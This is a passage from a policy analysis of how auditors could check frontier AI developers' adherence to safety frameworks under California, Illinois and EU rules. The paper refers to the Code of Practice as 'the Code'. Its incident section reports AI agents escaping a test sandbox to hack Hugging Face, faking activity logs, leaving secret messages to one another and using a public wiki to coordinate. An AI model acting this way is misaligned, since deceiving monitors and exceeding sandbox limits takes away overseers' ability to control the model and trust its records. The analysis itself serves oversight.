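|---|---|
| Theft of, or unauthorised access or changes to, model weights, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the required scale |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguable |

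Deception counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence became available in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring.

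The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

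They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. A reasonable reply is that the statute requires evidence of increased risk, not of catastrophic harm, and that its list of causes includes both evading a developer's control and attacking computers without human oversight. But the risk must increase "materially". Like Larkfield's fourfold increase in compute, that has to be measured against a baseline, and the statute gives none. A developer could say that the agents revealed a skill it already knew about.

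The Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings, and his statement was an official's opinion, not a court ruling. The log-faking makes the case for reporting stronger than it was in July, although a developer could still reasonably dispute the increase in risk. No SB 53 report of the breach is known. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

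A report might not have helped an auditor much anyway. The state's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list details this would leave out, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how secure the test environment was. An auditor would need those details to check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures for incidents and internal use.

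#### The Code's five-day rule

The Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach fits that description well. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the intruder could run its own code on a live server and was active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days.

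Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the European Commission. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that officials later said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public. If that means before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, OpenAI met the deadline as long as it first learned of its models' involvement on or after 16 July.

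Only internal records could confirm that date. The agent actions that Hugging Face recovered ran from 9 to 13 July. If a message showed that an OpenAI manager had linked the company's models to the attack as early as 13 July, a notification on 20 July would be late. An auditor would also need to see the notification itself, because an early warning to officials may not contain everything the Code requires in an initial report.

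The reach of the AI Act's own reporting duty is less certain for models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised this question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future incidents. The Code is clearer because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development.

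#### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI's reporting of other incidents looks less complete. Independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the event may not have been serious enough to report, but OpenAI itself both described the event and judged how serious it was.

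In another case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, using only traces left on the site. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about the wiki, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI did not report the case. The spokesman may have meant a report about something else, and outsiders cannot check because the AI Office does not publish the reports.

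OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover the Hugging Face breach but might not cover agents leaving messages on a wiki that anyone can edit. Such messages can still be an early sign that a company has lost track of what its agents are doing.

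### What public evidence can support

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told state investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is correct, someone relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

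OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and their inquiry added valuable evidence, including the faked logs. But it covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. An adherence check would have to cover much of what the inquiry left out.

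Public evidence can reveal a broken commitment more easily than it can confirm compliance. If Larkfield promises outside testing before every release and then reports that no outsider tested its latest model, a reader can identify the breach from those two documents. If Larkfield reports that outsiders did test the model, the reader has only the company's word until the testers confirm it or someone inspects the records. Without access, an examiner can complete the content check in California, confirm that a transparency report contains the required summaries, and list any contradictions. The most the examiner can say about adherence is that Larkfield claims to have followed its framework and has published nothing that contradicts the claim.

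## Bringing in an independent auditor

An independent auditor with access to Larkfield's logs, approvals and internal messages could go beyond the company's own account. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to hire an auditor to check whether it followed its framework. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and California has passed two laws on who may carry them out.

### What SB 53 and the Code require instead

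SB 53 requires a large frontier developer only to disclose how and to what extent it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A developer can meet this requirement without having anyone check whether it follows its framework.

The Code normally requires independent external evaluators to test a model before release. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code and one for a signatory that cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. These evaluators examine the model rather than the developer's conduct. To check adherence, the Code relies mainly on the signatory's own Framework assessment and internal assurance.

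### What Illinois auditors must check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it closely follows SB 53's definitions and thresholds. Frameworks must cover the same ten topics, so a developer could use one document in both states.

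The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit is the Act's main addition, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York.

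"This Section" means Section 10, which requires a developer to:

- write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on the ten topics;
- review the framework every year and publish any material changes;
- publish transparency reports;
- send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its framework.

The act covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer followed the incident procedure in its own framework, but would check whether it met the state's 72-hour reporting deadline only if the framework repeats that deadline.

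#### Adherence or adequacy

Illinois requires a content check and an adherence check, but not an adequacy check. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe any material deviations, and recommend better ways of "ensuring compliance". None of these tasks requires deciding whether the developer's thresholds or safeguards are adequate for the risk. If Brackwater follows its ten-sentence framework, an Illinois auditor should report that it complied, even though its only safeguard is a warning in the terms of use.

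Section 10 does require a framework to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deploying a model, but the developer carries out that review. The auditor can check that Brackwater's chief executive read the engineer's note and considered the warning, without having to agree that the warning was adequate.

The auditor must also provide a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to implement the rules. An auditor could therefore criticise a safety committee that cannot delay a launch. This assessment is useful, but it covers the developer's ability to keep its promises, not whether the promises are strong enough.

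The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a better way to address actual danger. Suppose Larkfield knows from testing that its model can coach a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, but publicly claims that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. An auditor who finds the test results could report a deviation from Section 10 even though Larkfield followed its framework. However, the ban has the same good-faith exception as California's, and a developer can largely avoid the ban by making no claims about its models' safety.

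Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair as long as readers understand that the auditor verifies compliance rather than safety. The act omits the clarity test in California's July 2025 draft. An Illinois auditor who finds a framework too vague to test will have to say so when describing the audit's methods, or treat the vagueness as a failure to describe one of the ten topics.

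#### Access, independence and publication

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a finding if the developer disputes it a year later. One solution is for the developer to store the auditor's notes securely and promise in the contract not to alter or destroy them.

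The act does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or use the model. Like California's, its whistleblower protections do not include auditors among the people to whom employees may safely disclose concerns. The auditor should settle both points in the contract.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. However, the developer still chooses the auditor. The act does not require the developer to change auditors after a certain number of years, nor does it expressly stop the auditor from selling consulting services to the developer.

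Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The public would see much more than under California's July 2025 draft. But Illinois officials have no clear right to an unredacted copy, because the access they can request is also subject to redactions.

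### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, the definition appears to include audits of whether they do so.

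The auditor must tell the client whether the client followed its internal safety protocols, to the extent that they fall within the audit's scope. The report must also disclose anything within that scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This requirement is valuable because AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access. If a developer withholds its test logs, the report will at least record that. But only the client is entitled to the report, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it.

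The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not examine their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final text lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

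METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why an auditor's independence depends on more than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, and that it relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. Credits spent on the investigation are closer to an expense than a reward. The choice of model is a harder problem, because a related model might overlook the behaviour METR was looking for. An auditor can reduce that risk by having people, or another company's model, examine a sample of the same logs.

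SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers each applicant's expertise and independence. Developers can then choose whether to hire a designated organisation.

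An earlier version of SB 813 included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" in its definition of a covered audit, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That standard could have provided the outside benchmark that an adequacy check needs. Another earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed in lawsuits that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This gives developers less reason to hire a verifier, or to look for a lenient one, than that presumption would have.

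| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must undergo an audit** | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Criteria** | Section 10, including compliance with the framework | The state law at issue, and internal protocols within the audit's scope | Methods that the verification organisation proposes |
| **Access** | All materials reasonably necessary | No right, but the auditor must report gaps | No right |
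| **Independence** | No financial interests or payment by result | No impairing interests, auditing one's own work, or job negotiations during the audit | No control by the assessed party or payment by result |
| **Who receives the report** | The developer, with a redacted copy to two state bodies | The client | No rule for reports on developers; annual reports on the verifier's own methods go to the state |
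| **What becomes public** | A summary and the redacted report | Information about the auditor | The state's criteria for designation |

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the California laws as a first step towards audit requirements (MLex, 2026). If the legislature adds an audit requirement to SB 53, it will already have rules for auditors, but it will still have to decide what criteria they should assess developers against.

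At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory could drop its auditor without breaking the law. It is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois can accept a federal substitute for its act only if the substitute requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act.

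### What the auditor examines

"We audited the framework" could mean several things. Auditors of cloud companies and other service providers commonly distinguish between a procedure's description, its design and its operation. Larkfield's promise to give every new model a biology test before release illustrates the distinction.

| What the auditor examines | Question | Main evidence | What a clean result leaves open |
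|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Does Larkfield have the procedure it describes? | The exam, staff instructions, interviews | Whether the procedure can prevent an untested release |
| Design | If staff followed the procedure, would every model take the exam before release? | The approval system and who can override it | Whether staff followed it |
| Operation | Did every model released in 2028 take the exam first? | Dated results and approvals for the whole year | Whether the exam measures the danger |

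The scope of a design examination depends on the developer's objective, so it does not always check adequacy. If Larkfield's objective is to test every model before release, the auditor only needs to look for ways around the approval system. If the objective is to prevent its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor must judge whether the testing can do that, which requires an outside benchmark.

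An auditor checking adherence must examine how the framework operated in practice. This could be difficult in the first Illinois audits, because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. An audit in February 2028 would have only a month of legally required conduct to examine, and perhaps no model releases. The act does not specify what period each audit must cover, so the developer and auditor should agree to cover a full year, even if that delays the first report.

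### How much assurance the auditor gives

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and states a positive opinion: "Larkfield followed these commitments in all material respects." For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work and states that it found nothing to suggest that Larkfield had failed to follow the commitments.

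Suppose staff opened Larkfield's model weights 1,000 times last year, and each occasion needed a manager's approval. If 5 per cent lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 28 per cent chance of containing no violations (0.95²⁵). A sample of 59 would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. An auditor who checked 25 and found no violations might reasonably report that, but would need stronger evidence to give a positive opinion that Larkfield had complied. The auditor can check every instance of rare, important events such as model releases.

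The Illinois act doesn't specify a level of assurance. Its requirement to report whether the developer substantially complied suggests reasonable assurance, since a statement that no problems came to light does not quite answer that question. The act also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which in the United States usually means the rules for auditing financial statements. The accounting profession's attestation standards, which AB 1405 mentions by name, fit a safety framework better.

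At either level, the auditor can reach four types of conclusion:

- **Unmodified:** Larkfield followed the commitments in all material respects.
- **Qualified:** Larkfield followed them except in a specific respect, such as releasing one model before its exam, or the auditor lacked evidence about one part.
- **Adverse:** the failures were so serious and widespread that Larkfield did not follow the commitments as a whole.
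- **Disclaimer:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach any conclusion, and the gap could affect much of the audit.

If a developer refuses to show any records of internal use, an auditor should qualify or disclaim its conclusion, depending on how much of the audit the missing records affect. A clean report with a footnote about the missing records would mislead readers.

### What happened under the Digital Services Act

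The EU already requires audits in an area where the benchmarks are unsettled. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on compliance with the act, and the audited company must publish the report.

Some obligations use words that auditors could interpret differently. For example, platforms must handle notices about illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". In the first audit reports, published in late 2024, some auditors relied on the platforms' own definitions of unclear terms. If one platform defines "timely" as within a day and another as within a week, both can get a positive opinion even if one takes much longer to handle notices.

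The duty to reduce systemic risks is the one most like a frontier safety framework. The act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but it is much easier to confirm that a platform held meetings and adopted measures than to show that those measures reduced harm to teenagers or elections.

An auditor of an AI developer has fewer externally set criteria to apply than an auditor of a platform under the Digital Services Act. That act sets the obligations and leaves platforms to interpret some of the words, whereas a developer under SB 53 or the Illinois act also writes most of the commitments. Publishing the developer's definitions next to the auditor's conclusion would let readers see how much the result depends on those definitions.

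### Wording the conclusion

When the client wrote the criteria, the auditor should state the framework's name, version and author, and the period covered. ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to warn readers when the criteria serve a specific purpose and may not suit another. Readers must be able to see the criteria, which is straightforward for a framework published in California. A signatory that gives its full framework only to the AI Office would have to share it with the intended users or publish the parts that the auditor tested.

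A sound conclusion for Larkfield might read:

> We examined whether Larkfield followed 31 commitments from 1 January to 31 December 2028. The commitments come from version 2.1 of the Frontier AI Framework, which Larkfield wrote. Appendix A lists them, the meanings we agreed for unclear terms, and nine others that were too vague to test. We did not assess whether Larkfield's tests, thresholds or safeguards are sufficient to prevent catastrophic harm. In our opinion, Larkfield followed the 31 commitments in all material respects, except that it released one of its five new models six days before giving that model the required biology exam.

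This is a qualified conclusion with reasonable assurance. A customer can find out which promise Larkfield broke, and an insurer can see that it still needs to investigate whether the exam is any good. Listing the nine untestable commitments also matters, because otherwise a reader might think the auditor had checked the whole framework.

The following version claims too much:

> We have independently audited Larkfield's safety programme and certify that its models are safe. Larkfield complies with SB 53 and meets the highest industry standards.

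An adherence check does not justify calling a model "safe", because Larkfield's exam does not measure whether a model can coach a novice. The claim "complies with SB 53" also covers duties that the auditor did not examine, such as reporting incidents and running an anonymous channel for employees. The auditor does not identify the industry standards or the period, or mention the late exam.

Larkfield might still publish a summary like this alongside a sound report. In Illinois, readers could compare the summary with the redacted report and find the exception. The next year's auditor would also have to consider whether the summary violated Section 10, which prohibits materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework.

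## Dealing with changes to the framework

If Larkfield releases a model without giving it the biology exam, an auditor has to establish whether the framework still required the exam at the time of release. SB 53 and the Code both let a developer change its framework, including by removing commitments, but they differ on what the developer must record and who learns of the change.

### The rules on changes

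*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer can meet this duty by rereading the document and changing nothing, so an auditor should ask for a dated record of the review. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. It also doesn't require developers to number versions or keep old ones online.

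The Code, which Zacherl reproduces, is stricter about records. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. As with a new framework, the signatory must give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming an update. The signatory must also keep the framework at least state of the art, so a well-explained change can still violate the Code if it leaves the framework below that level.

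### A promise dropped ten days before launch

Version 2.1 of Larkfield's framework promises that every new model will take the biology exam before release.

- **Day 0:** Larkfield's managers drop the promise.
- **Day 10:** Larkfield releases a model that has not taken the exam.
- **Day 25:** Larkfield publishes version 2.2, which omits the promise, with a justification.

Larkfield met California's 30-day deadline. Whether it broke its framework on day 10 depends on when version 2.2 replaced version 2.1, and SB 53 doesn't specify that.

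On one reading, a change applies as soon as the developer adopts it. The statute gives a developer 30 days to publish a modification after it "makes" one, so a modification can exist before it is public. Version 2.2 would then be the criterion on day 10, and Larkfield would have complied.

The other reading is that the published text applies until the developer publishes a replacement. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the same framework it publishes. The 30-day rule sets a deadline for publishing changes but doesn't suspend the duty to follow the text still on the website. On this reading, version 2.1 would be the criterion, and Larkfield would have broken it.

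The publication reading is better, because under the other reading a developer could release a model under rules that nobody outside the company can read, which would defeat the purpose of a transparency law. But a court might hesitate to penalise a company for using a period that the legislature allowed. An auditor should check what the managers approved, then report the finding under both readings.

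| What the records show | Criterion on day 10 if changes apply on adoption | Criterion on day 10 if changes apply on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Managers approved the text of version 2.2 on day 0, with immediate effect | Version 2.2 | Version 2.1 |
| Managers agreed on day 0 to drop the exam, but approved the new text on day 20 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 |
| Managers approved the text on day 0, with effect from day 25 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 |

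In the second case, the decision on day 0 did not change the framework, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented" protocols. The auditor therefore needs the approved text, its editing history, the minutes of the meeting and the instructions to the staff who run the exam. If those staff were still preparing the exam on day 8, version 2.2 may not have been in force.

These records also guard against backdating. Suppose a manager discovers on day 12 that staff forgot the exam, then writes version 2.2 and dates it day 0. To an outsider, this looks the same as a planned change. A company that had planned the change could show this with a copy of the new text that it emailed to its board on day 0.

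The answer might be in Larkfield's framework. SB 53 requires every framework to describe how the developer updates it, and the developer must comply with that description. If version 2.1 states that changes take effect on publication, Larkfield violated its framework on day 10, regardless of when its managers approved the new text. Deleting that rule from version 2.2 would not change this, because Larkfield had to follow the update procedure in version 2.1 when replacing that version.

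Larkfield must also publish a transparency report by day 10, summarising the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If Larkfield claims compliance in that report while its website still shows the old framework, which includes an exam, readers will assume that the model took the exam. The claim could be materially misleading even if version 2.2 was already in force. Larkfield would be safer publishing version 2.2 with the model.

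#### The same facts under the Code

Suppose Larkfield has also signed the Code, day 0 is a Monday and there are no public holidays. If Larkfield confirmed version 2.2 on day 0, it had to give the AI Office access by day 7, three days before the launch. If it waited until day 25 to give access, it met the deadline only if it confirmed the update on day 18 or later, in which case version 2.1 still applied at the launch on day 10. A wait that long would therefore mean that Larkfield either missed the deadline or released the model in breach of its framework, and the date of confirmation would show which.

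Signatories must confirm a framework at least two weeks before launch, so confirming the update on day 0 might still have been too late for a launch on day 10. That rule comes from the measure on creating a framework, so it is unclear whether it covers updates. If it does, Larkfield could not rely on version 2.2 for a launch before day 14.

The reason for the change also matters more under the Code. Larkfield's multiple-choice exam was a poor test, and replacing it with a practical one would improve the framework. Removing it without a replacement could leave the framework below the state of the art. Whatever version 2.2 contains, Larkfield must still justify the release in its Model Report. But the public may never learn of the change, because the Code doesn't require a signatory to show its changelog to anyone except the AI Office.

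### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge and turned the promise of stronger security against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also added a public list of non-binding safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models.

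In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a separate post: tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards.

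The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version of the policy broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

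SB 53's rule on modifications probably did not apply to version 3.0, because Anthropic's framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic still did more than the rule would have required, by publishing the new text and its reasons for the changes on the day the policy took effect. It is less clear whether the Code's rules applied. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so an auditor should check whether any part of the policy belongs to the framework that the AI Office holds.

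Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in under five months. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records the changes.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | A change that could affect an auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Requires Risk Reports every three to six months |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report |
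| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Sharing an unredacted Risk Report with 500 employees, but not with others who had regular clearance, would break Anthropic's policy as it stood in June but not as it stood in August. This change matters because Anthropic has promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer covering all of 2026 would need to apply at least six versions, including version 2.2, which was in force until February. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping past versions and their effective dates on its website, along with marked-up comparisons for several of them (Anthropic, 2026).

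The list also shows why "material" needs a definition. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 mostly clarifications, but acknowledged some substantive changes in the new threshold for automated research. A developer that made a similar change to its SB 53 framework and considered it immaterial might publish no justification. The auditor should compare the two texts and check whether the new one would change the result for any model or decision.

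### OpenAI's revisions

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reported that overall risk must not increase as a result. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* linked the exception to growing competitive pressure. It reported that OpenAI presented the exception as a way to respond to outside developments and insisted that it would make any changes cautiously and publicly. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

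This revision came three months before the Code was published and more than eight months before SB 53 took effect, so neither regime's rules applied to it. But an exception like this could cause problems in a legally required framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify changes to its framework, and relaxing a safeguard under an existing exception doesn't change the framework. An auditor should therefore ask for a record of each time the developer used an exception, as well as every new version of the framework.

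A developer can also modify its framework by replacing one document with another. OpenAI's reply in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework in February 2026. If that was still true when OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, the change was a material modification, because the new document omits the promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI would then have had until 27 June to publish a justification, and an auditor should check whether it explained that omission.

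OpenAI announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, citing the Hugging Face breach and evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had underscored their urgency (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the text of its framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power. eWeek described the next version of the framework as still in preparation. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*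 (2026), posted on 18 November, describes further new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. No new version of the framework is known as of early December 2026.

For an auditor, the text of the voluntary policy is therefore still version 2. OpenAI can be stricter than version 2 requires without breaching it. But if OpenAI later dropped the new monitoring, the auditor could not call that a breach, because version 2 never required the monitoring.

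SB 53's 30-day rule does not apply to this rewrite as long as the Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary policy. However, the breach was probably serious enough for the Code to require a Framework assessment of the separate framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. After such an assessment, a signatory must make any appropriate update without undue delay. The AI Office can check whether OpenAI complied, but the public cannot.

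Independent archives can help outsiders track changes to a public framework, but their records need careful reading. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors companies' web pages, recorded different digital fingerprints for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 21 July and 11 August. A fingerprint is a code calculated from a page's contents, so any edit changes it, and here OpenAI had only swapped a featured article. The comparison also cannot show that the full framework stayed the same, because it covered only eight sentences.

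### Escaping a promise by amending it

If a developer can delete any commitment that becomes inconvenient, its framework may not constrain it when that matters most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) welcomed SB 53 as a way to stop developers from abandoning commitments "quietly", but a developer has up to 30 days to disclose even a material change to its legally required framework. SB 53 also doesn't stop a developer from openly abandoning a commitment for a bad reason.

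The main argument for allowing changes is that fixed promises would lock in immature methods. For example, a law that froze Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have preserved two rules that the company later changed. The first required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one made staff prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The second rule required a sixfold buffer between its models and a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped this rule because it could not measure the buffer reliably.

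Williams and Freund add that a company that doesn't intend to keep a promise has an incentive to play down the danger. They conclude that it was better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly, though they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything like Risk Reports.

Dropping a promise does not always make a company less cautious. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. But if Anthropic had not delayed, an auditor could not have held it to a general promise to pause, because no such promise remained.

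The case for flexibility is convincing, but it does not justify letting a weaker promise take effect before anyone outside the company has read it. California could require developers to publish a weaker promise 30 days before relying on it, while letting stricter rules take effect immediately. Larkfield could still replace a bad exam, but it would have to tell the public before the launch instead of 15 days after. The objection is weaker against the Code, because a signatory that deletes a promise must still keep its framework state of the art and the risks acceptable.

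Even under current law, auditors can make it easier to spot when a developer changes its framework to escape a commitment. They should test each event against the version in force that day, so that a later change to a six-month interval would not excuse an evaluation that was three days late under the old interval. They should also list the commitments that the developer removed during the period. If Larkfield's auditor reports that the company dropped the exam ten days before releasing a model it had not tested with that exam, readers can judge the company's justification.

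## Judging whether the framework demands enough

Larkfield's auditor can report that the company dropped its biology exam, but this does not show whether the framework required enough before or after the change. An adequacy check would address that question, and it needs a benchmark that the developer did not write. The most direct benchmark would be a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, but neither SB 53 nor the Code sets one. The Code does contain other standards that an examiner can argue from, while SB 53 contains very little that an examiner could use this way.

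### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

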